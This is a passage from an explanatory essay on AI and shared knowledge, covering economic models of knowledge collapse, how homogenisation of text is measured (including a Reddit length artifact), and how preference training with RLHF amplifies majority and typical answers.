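In Peterson's simulation, the reward for learning rises as knowledge disappears, because the people who recover neglected ideas profit from them, much as an inventor profits from a patent. The reward falls in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, because nobody can restore general knowledge alone or charge others for doing so. Real societies reward some people for recovering or sharing knowledge, through patents, professorships and consulting fees, so the actual effect probably lies between the two.

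People may also notice when copied answers stop working. *Rogers' paradox* is the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, since copiers rely on others to do the harder work of learning firsthand. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could also learn from an AI that followed the population's average. The paradox remained with the AI added, but disappeared when people could learn for themselves after copying failed.

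Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model by Acemoglu and colleagues has no overlapping generations and no differences in what people value, so everyone reduces their effort together. Robbins points to research on the evolutionary role of grandmothers, who use decades of experience to help their dependants survive. Senior experts similarly often pass on and check knowledge because that is their role or because they care about their apprentices, and they still have those reasons when an AI solves their immediate problems.

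Robbins is right that such people would change the mathematics, because general knowledge can no longer fall to zero if they add even a small fixed amount each period. But people may still be worse off than they were without AI. In the example with the highly accurate AI, adding 0.1 per period stops the decline at about 0.61, where the payoff is 0.48, compared with 0.53 without AI. If AI discourages novices from learning, there will also be fewer experts in thirty years to do what the grandmother does, unless somebody pays people to acquire that expertise. Robbins does propose paid positions in which senior practitioners check and correct what AI systems produce.

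### When AI produces knowledge itself

Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their basic model that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's weakest assumption. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now part of biologists' shared knowledge. AI systems also proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026.

An extension of the model deals with this possibility by adding a constant term for synthetic data, meaning new information that AI produces without human effort:

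1 / (next X) = 1 / (X + K × e + S) + D

If S is above zero, general knowledge never disappears completely, for the same reason as with Robbins's grandmothers. More accurate advice still lowers the level at which general knowledge settles. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that their main results hold as long as synthetic data can't fully replace human learning.

That conclusion is correct about the direction of the effect on knowledge, but people could still end up much better off. If S is 1 in the example with the highly accurate AI, general knowledge settles at about 1.59 and the payoff at 0.67, compared with 0.53 before AI. To keep the payoff at 0.53, the machines need to supply only about 0.18 per period, roughly a fiftieth of the 9.3 that human effort added before AI. This is enough because the first pieces of general knowledge are the most valuable, and because people now have excellent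 advice about their own cases.

The size of S will depend on the field. Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to work best where a machine can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. The mathematical results are of this kind, so they are weaker evidence about bedside medicine or family law, where checking an answer may take years or require human judgement.

### Why welfare rises and then falls with accuracy

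With no synthetic data, the long-run payoff in the example is 0.53 without AI. It rises to 0.57 at an AI accuracy of 0.25 and 0.60 at 0.5, then falls to 0.57 at 0.75 and 0.42 at 0.9. Above the threshold, it approaches zero.

More accurate AI advice always helps people with the decision in front of them, but the gain shrinks as the advice improves. Losing general knowledge does more damage when less of it remains. The overall benefit to society therefore peaks when the AI is moderately accurate. Society can go past that peak even when each person who uses the more accurate AI is making the right choice for themselves.

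Pooling human knowledge more effectively has no such drawback. It increases general knowledge, which directly improves decisions and makes people's own learning more worthwhile. In the example, doubling K raises the accuracy threshold from 0.90 to 1.07. When pooling capacity is large, however, the benefit grows slowly because the threshold rises only with the logarithm of that capacity.

AI may also improve pooling. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that an assistant could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that less effort produces more public knowledge. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, however, effort shrinks exponentially as advice improves. If α is 1.2, each extra unit of AI accuracy would therefore have to multiply pooling capacity about twelvefold to keep general knowledge from vanishing as AI becomes extremely accurate.

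The economist Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that the model understates the danger because it leaves out businesses that profit from predicting individuals. Markets pay well for these predictions and poorly for checking claims or repeating experiments, so companies have little reason to maintain shared knowledge. Fetzer calls for universities, public agencies and other institutions to reward verification, and for people to share knowledge while sharing less personal data. Fetzer offers no measurements, and the claim that skilled trades in Britain have already suffered a form of knowledge collapse is conjecture. But the remedy is close to the one the model best supports, because such institutions would improve the pooling of knowledge.

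### The proposal to limit the accuracy of advice

If too much accuracy does harm, a regulator could in principle make AI advice less accurate, which Acemoglu and colleagues model as adding random error to it. To reduce accuracy from 1.5 to about 0.5, the best level in the example, the added error would need twice the variance of the AI's own error.

The paper proposes a policy with two phases. First, a temporary moratorium on personalised advice forces people to learn until general knowledge is safely above the tipping level. The regulator then allows the AI back but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that gives the highest long-run payoff. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes both phases as generally necessary. In the paper, however, a society that still has enough general knowledge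 can skip the moratorium.

The proof that this policy is best counts only average welfare over an infinite future, so it ignores any harm done during a moratorium of finite length, such as harm to patients who get a wrong diagnosis in those years. The regulator would also need to know the best accuracy for each field, which depends on the elasticity that nobody has measured. If AI adds enough knowledge of its own, as in the example with S = 1, the cap could do more harm than good.

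Robbins objects that humans didn't solve the problem of feeding children by "garbling the food supply to force children to forage". Kallel and El Louadi doubt that governments could enforce a cap, because no company wants to make its product worse and a country that limits its own AI may fall behind others. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic, and prefer to improve the pooling of checked human knowledge. In the model, better pooling raises welfare whatever the elasticity, which supports their preference.

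### An AI that learns from beliefs it has shaped

Shared knowledge can also become distorted without shrinking. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a standard model of how opinions spread. Everybody starts with an independent guess about some number. In each round, they replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to. Eventually they all agree, with or without AI, so the paper compares the shared belief with the plain average of the original guesses, which is the best estimate available.

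The AI learns from everyone's current beliefs, and people then give its output some weight when they update their own:

next output = ρ × last output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs

A low ρ means that the AI updates quickly. The weights reflect whose views are most common in its training data.

Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority group, and two people are five times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. The majority makes up 67% of the population, but without AI its original guesses get 76% of the weight in the final belief, because its members mostly hear one another while minority members hear a good deal from the majority.

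The next case adds an AI that weights the groups by their size. Majority members give its output a weight of 5%, and minority members give it 80%. If the AI updates quickly, with ρ = 0.1, the formulas put the majority's final influence at 79%, which is worse than without AI. If it updates slowly, with ρ = 0.9, the figure is 72%, which is better. The slow AI keeps much of its first output, which it formed from the original guesses before people had influenced one another. The fast AI soon replaces that output with beliefs it has helped to shape.

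Fast updating isn't always harmful. If both groups give the AI a weight of 20%, even the fast version reduces the majority's influence to 72%. But developers don't know exactly who relies on their AI or how divided a society is. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that when an AI updates faster than a certain speed, practically no single choice of training weights improves on having no AI across every pattern of reliance and a wide range of social division. Below that speed, some choices do. This is a very demanding test, so an AI that fails it may still help in most real situations. The theorem also doesn't give the limit as a number of months between training runs.

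Giving the minority extra weight in the training data doesn't reliably solve the problem. When both groups rely on the AI only slightly and to the same degree, the extra weight helps at intermediate levels of division. In a well-mixed society it overcorrects, and in a deeply divided one the groups communicate too little to limit the AI's influence.

### One global AI or several local ones

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues then consider two topics and two groups, each with first-hand information about only one of the topics. One group might know about the local health system and the other about the local job market. A local aggregator covers one topic and learns about it only from the informed group. That group also relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. The aggregator could be a specialised AI, a local newspaper or a professional association.

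Local aggregators bring beliefs about both health and jobs closer to the truth than having no aggregator. If a single global AI replaces them, beliefs about at least one of these topics become less accurate. To do well on health, the AI has to give more weight to the group that knows about health, but the same weights make it worse on jobs.

The proof requires the global AI to use the same training weights for every topic. A chatbot that learned to give more weight to nurses on hospitals and to employers on vacancies would avoid the conflict, even if one company ran it for the whole world. The case for local sources therefore depends on how well a global AI can identify which people are reliable on each topic. That case is probably strongest for knowledge that few people have and that rarely appears in writing, because a global AI has little chance to learn whose information is reliable.

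## How sameness is measured and how the measures mislead

In the economic models, each output is a single number, such as how funny a wedding speech is, so it is easy to calculate how alike the outputs are. Researchers who study real speeches, essays or forum posts must first turn the text into numbers. A poor choice at this step can make sameness appear to rise when it hasn't, or hide a real rise.

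### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Most studies measure sameness with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that represents a text. A program called an encoder produces this list. Developers train sentence encoders on pairs of sentences so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

It helps to picture each list as an arrow. "My dog is ill" and "The puppy feels unwell" should point in almost the same direction, and a soup recipe should point somewhere else. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a group of n texts, researchers usually average it over all the pairs:

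mean pairwise similarity = (sum of the cosines of all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose arrows at 0, 60 and 90 degrees represent three people's answers. The angles between them are 60, 90 and 30 degrees, with cosines of 0.5, 0 and 0.87, so the mean cosine is about 0.46. If the third person adopts the second person's answer, the cosines become 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the mean rises to 0.67.

A similarity score of 0.67 doesn't show homogenisation on its own, because people who answer the same question always write somewhat similar texts. The score has to be compared with the similarity expected without homogenisation. Answers from people who did the same task without AI can provide that baseline, but the *Artificial Hivemind* study of chatbots lacks one.

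Embeddings also mix up wording and meaning. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives the example of two people who both suggested eating more fruit every day but phrased it differently, so their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. Two chatbot-generated ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71, largely because both came with sensors, tracking and an app. One could reply that two gadgets with the same sensors and app are variations on one idea, so the right score depends partly on what counts as an idea.

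Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *StructSim*, asked 12 engineers which of two variants was more similar to an original design. Whole-text embeddings from two encoders matched the engineers' majority choice in 51% to 52% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. The test was deliberately hard, since a language model had written the variants to differ in specific ways, and the results depended heavily on the type of difference. The better encoder matched the engineers' choice 94% of the time when only one variant kept the original's core mechanism and both changed how it was built, but 5% of the time when both kept the mechanism and only one kept a supporting feature.

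### Counting distinct ideas

Researchers can instead sort ideas into kinds and count the kinds. Human coders can recognise the same idea in different words, but they are slow and tend to confuse variety with quality. Deng and colleagues used a language model to label each fitness idea by area of fitness, psychological need and product form. A second model chose the same label 77% of the time.

A plain count treats a kind that appears once like one that appears a thousand times. The effective number of ideas, which comes from ecology, corrects for this. If p is the share of ideas that belong to each kind, then

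effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The effective number of kinds is the exponential of the entropy of their shares, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. If 100 bakery names divide equally among four kinds, the effective number is 4. If 97 are puns and the other three kinds have one name each, it is about 1.2.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) extends this to unsorted texts. It divides the table of similarities between all the texts by the number of texts, then uses the eigenvalues of the result in place of the shares. Roughly, each eigenvalue measures how much of the group lies along one independent direction. For the arrows at 0, 60 and 90 degrees, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the three texts count as about 1.9 distinct ones.

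Mean pairwise similarity is a poor substitute for such a count. Suppose a large set of texts is divided equally among unrelated topics, and texts on the same topic are identical. The mean similarity is then about 1 divided by the number of topics. Going from 10 topics to 50 lowers it only from 0.10 to 0.02, although the effective number rises fivefold. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on artificial data and Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them and how far apart they were. Several measures, including the Vendi score, did better than mean pairwise distance, which Su and colleagues advise against using. However, the performance of mean pairwise distance varied with the encoder, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

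Better measures still give different results. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) used a version of the Vendi score to count 73 AI-built websites as about 12 distinct designs. Grouping the same sites into types gave 6 or 8, depending on the formula. Deng and colleagues compared people's fitness ideas with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on five measures. The people's ideas were more varied on all five, but the gap was 5 to 7 standard deviations on the three category-based measures and 4.6 and 16.4 on the two embedding-based ones. The standard deviations describe how much the scores vary between random groups of ten participants. Such measures are therefore more reliable for showing which set of ideas is more varied than for showing by how much.

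### Measures of vocabulary and syntax

Simpler measures use only the words in the texts. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each text shares with the others. A compression ratio measures how far a program such as gzip can shrink the combined texts, since repeated phrases take up less space. To measure repeated sentence structure, researchers can replace every word with its part of speech before compressing the texts.

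Many of these measures depend on length, because words and phrases are more likely to recur in a longer text. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), a set of full news articles compressed by a factor of 2.62, but the first three sentences of the same articles compressed by a factor of only 2.37. To limit this effect, *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) cut its texts to a fixed length before counting distinct words and phrases.

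Wording and ideas can also change separately. Programmers often set a "random seed", an arbitrary number that makes their results repeatable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* reports that, among entries with a seed on the machine-learning contest site Kaggle, the share using 42 rose from about 42% at ChatGPT's release to 92% in May 2026. The number is a reference to a Douglas Adams novel and doesn't affect how a contestant approaches the problem. Before comparing real entries, the study tested its measures on artificial programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. The word-based measure grouped the programs by their names and the embeddings grouped them by method, so the two measured different things.

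### How text length passed for homogenisation on Reddit

In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on Reddit had started to write more alike after ChatGPT's release and that progressives had not. The study covered six million comments posted between 2019 and 2025 on r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Liu has since replaced it with a reanalysis, *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), which finds no reliable difference between the two groups and attributes the earlier result to text length.

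Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, explain what went wrong. The original study used DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences. DeBERTa produces a vector for each token, and Liu averaged these to get one vector per comment. All the vectors share a large common part, so even two random comments had a similarity of 0.92. Averaging over more tokens cancels out more of what is particular to a comment and leaves the common part, so longer comments look more alike.

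Suppose the vectors for two unrelated comments share a part of length 3, and each also has an individual part of length 1 at right angles to the shared part and to the other individual part. Their cosine is 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.90. If the comments were longer and averaging halved the individual parts, the cosine would rise to 9 / 9.25 = 0.97, although the comments would be just as unrelated. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that averaging and changes of subject within a text cause this crowding, rather than length itself. Longer comments probably involve more of both.

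Liu and Shu tested the explanation by cutting 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to different lengths, which kept the writers and topics the same. Mean similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 words. That increase of 0.064 is about eight times the rise of 0.0081 that the original study reported for conservatives.

On r/AskConservatives, the average comment by a right-wing user shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stabilised. The sameness measure therefore fell for several years and then levelled off. Liu's statistical method projected the earlier decline beyond December 2022 and compared the projection with the actual values. Because the decline had stopped, the actual values were higher than projected, and the gap looked like a sudden rise in sameness.

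Liu and Shu then ran a length placebo, replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length from any group and any month. This kept the changes in length but removed any link to who was writing, when or about what. The placebo still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and progressives. A separate simulation, which drew all the comments from a single pool and cut them to the lengths seen in each month, reproduced 78%.

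When the researchers used a sentence encoder on all six million comments and compared only those of similar length, the difference fell to zero. Even with DeBERTa, controlling for length cut the difference by almost three quarters, and the remainder was not statistically significant. The only change that remained after controlling for length was that left-wing and right-wing comments within each forum had moved closer together between 2019 and 2022, and this had stopped before ChatGPT arrived.

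### The same error on Stack Exchange

Comments on Reddit had become shorter, but Liu and Shu found that answers had become longer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They analysed 575,000 answers from 2018 to early 2024. On two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, the DeBERTa measure jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. This looks like what one would expect if people were pasting in chatbot answers.

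But answers on both sites had grown longer, from 103 to 109 words on one and from 95 to 110 on the other. The length placebo rose by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations, more than the real answers did. Once Liu and Shu accounted for length, they found no homogenisation on the technical sites with any encoder. People may still have been pasting in chatbot answers, and chatbots may be why the answers grew longer, but a change in length doesn't show that the content converged.

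### Which studies are exposed

Liu and Shu looked for other studies that measure homogenisation with embeddings, and rated how exposed each of 31 was to the same error. The table gives the number they rated at medium risk or higher:

| Encoder | Studies that don't compare periods | Studies that compare periods |
|---|---|---|
| Language model not trained to compare texts | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Sentence encoder | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
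| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 19 | 6 of 12 |

A high rating means the conditions for the error exist, but the result may still be right. None of the 12 studies that compare periods adjusts its similarity scores for length, as far as Liu and Shu could verify. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* is one of the 12, so its finding that approaches stayed varied needs the same check as findings of convergence.

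Randomised experiments are more reliable because chance decides who gets the AI. Both groups write in the same weeks, on the same task and under the same rules, so changes over the years in comment length, membership and news can't produce a difference between them. In Liu and Shu's re-analysis of Doshi and Hauser's randomised experiment with short stories, the homogenising effect remained even with DeBERTa. Length can still distort the comparison, since AI may itself make people write more, but researchers can compare the two groups' lengths directly instead of guessing how length would have changed over several years.

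### A shared topic and a shared voice

Texts also become more alike when people discuss the same thing. In the week of an election, thousands of comments mention the same candidates and states, even if their writers disagree and have different styles.

Liu and Shu examined 30 political events they had chosen in advance. Similarity between comments in different threads rose in the week of the event and the week after, and returned to normal by the sixth week. Similarity among replies to the same post did not rise, which suggests that more people were discussing the event, but not in a more uniform way. Over the whole period, a simple measure of how far one topic dominated the week accounted for 78% of the weekly variation in similarity on r/AskALiberal and 44% on r/AskConservatives.

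The largest jump on r/AskALiberal came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. A study that compares the years before and after ChatGPT would count that jump as part of the AI era. Liu and Shu present this analysis only as a demonstration, because a single direction in the embeddings can't capture all of a topic. AI may also make topics more alike if chatbots steer people towards the same subjects, but a study needs separate evidence of that.

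### What to check in a study of homogenisation

The first thing to look for is the average length of the texts in each group or period. If the averages differ, the study should compare texts of similar length and report a length placebo, which takes little extra work because it reuses the existing embeddings. Using a sentence encoder helps but doesn't always remove the effect of length. When Liu and Shu lengthened the same comments from 10 words to 150, similarity rose from 0.45 to 0.61 with one encoder, BGE, and stayed almost flat with another.

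The study should also report the similarity of random pairs. If unrelated texts already score 0.9, the score has little room to reflect differences in meaning. Some researchers subtract the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescale the results, but this can reverse a real effect when one group's texts are more typical than the other's. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) recommends checking any result with several measures, and presuming it was never real if it disappears under a measure that text length doesn't affect.

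The choice of dates also affects the results of a before-and-after study. With data starting in 2019, Liu's corrected measure shows no clear shift among conservatives. With data starting in 2021, it shows both camps on r/AskConservatives becoming more uniform after ChatGPT, the left more than the right. Liu also tried every possible cut-off date from April 2019 to October 2025. The gap between the camps was larger at ChatGPT's release than at about 60% of the other dates, which gives no reason to single out ChatGPT.

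A finding of no change should come with an estimate of how large an effect the study could have missed. Liu's test for conservatives alone would usually detect a shift half the size of the one originally claimed. The comparison between the two camps would reliably detect only a difference of 3.5 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a substantial one.

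## How rewarding broadly liked responses narrows what a model says

If a thousand people type the same request into a chatbot, each reply is drawn from the same set of probabilities. If the model gives one answer a 98% probability, about 980 of them will get that answer. Preference training changes those probabilities, and the mathematics of the standard method implies that when a modest majority of raters prefer one answer, the trained model can end up giving it almost every time. This can happen even if the reward model has learned the raters' opinions perfectly.

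### From ratings to rewards

To turn raters' choices between two responses into rewards, developers typically use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose a user asks for a birthday poem, and 60% of raters prefer a rhyming poem, A, to an unrhymed one, B. The ratio of e^r(A) to e^r(B) must then be 60/40, or 1.5, so A's reward is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

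If developers trained the chatbot only to earn high rewards, it would learn to write only rhyming poems, and the same would happen if the raters had split 51–49, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for this kind of preference training.) Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

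objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the answers the model gives. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point.

At the best point, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. For that to hold, the reward minus β × ln(new probability / starting probability) has to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

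new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the results still have to add up to 1.

### How a modest majority takes over

With two answers, the formula becomes

new odds of A = starting odds of A × (share preferring A / share preferring B)^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. If the starting model writes both kinds of poem equally often, the odds of a rhyming poem become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the 60–40 split turns into roughly 98–2. The table shows how often the model would give the majority's answer for other splits, again with equal starting odds:

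| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split only because the starting odds were equal. If the starting model had written rhyming poems 90% of the time, the trained model would write them 93% of the time, although only 60% of raters prefer them. Xiao and colleagues emphasise this second distortion, in which the starting model's habits carry over into the trained one. At β = 0.1 the majority's preference mostly overrides those habits, so a model that started out rhyming 5% of the time would end up rhyming 75% of the time.

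The same arithmetic applies to opinions. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education, 15% a universal basic income and 10% tax cuts for the wealthy. With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the formula predicts that more than 99.99% of the model's answers will favour a higher minimum wage.

These figures describe where training would end if it ran to completion and the model could represent any set of probabilities. Developers can stop earlier, and Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI has done so. Stopping early leaves the model less narrow, but training still moves it towards the same lopsided end point.

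Amplifying a majority preference is useful when the minority is wrong. If 80% of raters know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model that answers "Canberra" 99.9999% of the time avoids the error the other 20% make. But the formula works the same way on matters of taste, so it suppresses the unrhymed poem just as it suppresses the wrong answer "Sydney".

This training also cannot distinguish a majority that reflects real preferences from one that doesn't. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this may be random error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often make up an opinion when asked for a rating. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If a similar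 reversal moved the preference between a rhyming poem and an unrhymed one from 60–40 to 40–60, the model would go from nearly always rhyming to almost never rhyming.

### How expert answers could vanish

Now suppose the question is about a rash. Answer A is clear and reassuring, while answer B is clumsier but mentions a warning sign that only a dermatologist would think to check. Of the 95 general raters, 70% prefer A, but all 5 specialists prefer B.

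Across the whole pool, support for A is 66.5%. With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, A gets about 99.9% of the answers. Without the specialists, A would get 99.98%, so their unanimous objection makes almost no difference. It would take 38 specialists to split the pool evenly.

This example illustrates how expert answers could vanish, but it does not measure any real system. It assumes that every rating counts equally and that everyone rates answers to every kind of question. A developer who had only doctors rate medical answers would get a different result. The example also assumes that specialists disagree with the general public and agree among themselves, and the evidence for both varies by field.

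The clearest split is in ratings of automatic summaries, where *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that crowdworkers agreed fairly well with one another (0.61 to 0.63), but their overall ratings had almost no relation to those of experts (0.07). Random carelessness wouldn't produce that agreement among crowdworkers, and the length of the summaries doesn't explain the split either. The crowdworkers evidently shared a standard that the experts did not. A reward model could learn that standard very accurately and still be useless for finding the summaries that experts prefer.

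*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) also finds almost no agreement between crowd raters and experts on coherence and relevance, and negative agreement on consistency and fluency. It appears to use the same collection of ratings, so it adds little independent support. It also tested two language models as judges, and both came closer to the experts than the crowd did on three of the four criteria. Replacing lay raters with models could therefore sometimes bring rewards closer to expert opinion. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that existing reward models and automatic measures often outperform non-expert raters, which gives developers a reason to pay for better raters.

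### Trained writers and general readers

Trained writers and general readers can prefer opposite things in literature. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to imitate the styles of 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave three chatbots of the time the same instructions. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them.

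The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages for writing quality, with an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the human. General readers leaned towards the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.82. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons 28 expert and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while the experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular literary devices.

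The trained writers were judging work by people with similar training, so some of their preference may be for a style that writing programmes teach. The general readers hardly agreed with one another (0.08, where 0 is chance) and chose the AI passage in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the chatbot. The formula changes weak preferences like this the most. If raters split 62–38 over two styles available to a chatbot, training with β = 0.1 would push it to use the more popular one 99% of the time.

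The study shows that further training can remove the style the experts disliked. It doesn't show that preference training produced that style, because it did not compare the chatbots with versions that lacked such training. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred its passages for quality about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70%. Before this training, the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the penalty the experts gave to text that an AI detector flagged, and afterwards for almost none.

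Lay people and experts disagree less about emotional support. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared their ratings of how well a chatbot's replies soothed the user, offered a new way to see the problem and endorsed the user's view. On a subset of 60 replies, average lay ratings agreed moderately with those of clinically trained experts, with agreement scores between 0.41 and 0.53. Individual lay raters agreed much less with one another, so averaging revealed a pattern that was hard to see in single ratings.

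Experts don't always agree on what makes a good response either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health using the same instructions. Their inter-rater reliability was 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. Interviews suggested that they rated the same reply differently because each had a different but coherent clinical philosophy. A developer who averaged their scores could lose two of the three approaches.

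### When the reward model gets an even split wrong

The analysis so far assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' opinions without error. A small error matters most when people are evenly divided. Suppose raters split 50–50 on two answers but the reward model scores them as if the split were 55–45. With β = 0.1, the trained model would give the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how well automatic scores match human ratings of responses to open questions, which have many acceptable answers. They collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each item. Some people scored single responses from 1 to 5, and others compared two responses to the same request. Jiang and colleagues compared the average human rating with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four language models acting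 as judges.

The automatic scores matched human ratings least well when responses were similarly good or when raters disagreed about them. This held across several ways of selecting such cases.

Part of that drop is statistical. When two responses are almost equally good, there is less difference to detect, so a scoring method's results will correlate less well with people's ratings even if its errors are no larger than usual. Average ratings are also less certain when raters disagree. The finding therefore doesn't prove that reward models make larger errors in these cases. But errors of ordinary size would be enough to turn a near-tie into a clear winner, and many open requests have several answers that people like about equally.

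### Raters who favour the familiar

People tend to like what they have met before and what they find easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour typical text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × ln(starting probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Because the starting model learned from human writing, the probability it gives to a text serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

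new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

If several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels out and only the power remains. Suppose a model tells three equally good coffee jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A power of 5 (α = 0.4 and β = 0.1) changes these shares to about 92%, 7% and 1%. This can happen when people find the first joke slightly more familiar, even if they don't find it funnier.

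To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset in which people had rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, using typicality scores from two models. A response's chance of being rated more helpful than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points higher if it was one standard deviation more typical than the rival than if it was one standard deviation less typical.

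In a second test across four datasets, five models without preference training gave a higher probability to the preferred response in about 52% to 62% of cases. One dataset contains ratings by GPT-4, so not all of this is evidence about human preferences.

Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A typical response may be better organised or easier to follow, and a rater who finds it more helpful for that reason isn't biased. The estimates of α may therefore partly reflect real differences in quality.

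The α values also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If all the answers are 100 tokens long, a per-token α of 0.57 has to be divided by 100, which gives a power of only about 1.06 when β is 0.1. For five-token answers, such as a name for a bakery, the power is about 2.1. Typicality bias could therefore have a substantial effect on short answers, but this measurement alone doesn't establish the power of 5 in the coffee example.

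### Asking for several answers at once

To get more varied answers without retraining a model, Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for several responses at once, along with their probabilities. In their example, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all return the same joke, while a single request for five jokes with their probabilities returns five different ones. They reason that a request for one joke has one most likely reply, but the most likely reply to a request for several jokes is a varied set.

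The method, which they call verbalized sampling, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The table gives the average diversity scores, which are 100 minus the average similarity between embeddings, expressed as a percentage:

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
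| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list accounts for more of the improvement than adding probabilities does. In human ratings of poems and stories, the probabilities made more difference. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.76 when it wrote a plain list and 3.06 when it added probabilities. For jokes, the plain list accounted for nearly all the gain. Larger models benefited more, while smaller ones sometimes wrote worse.

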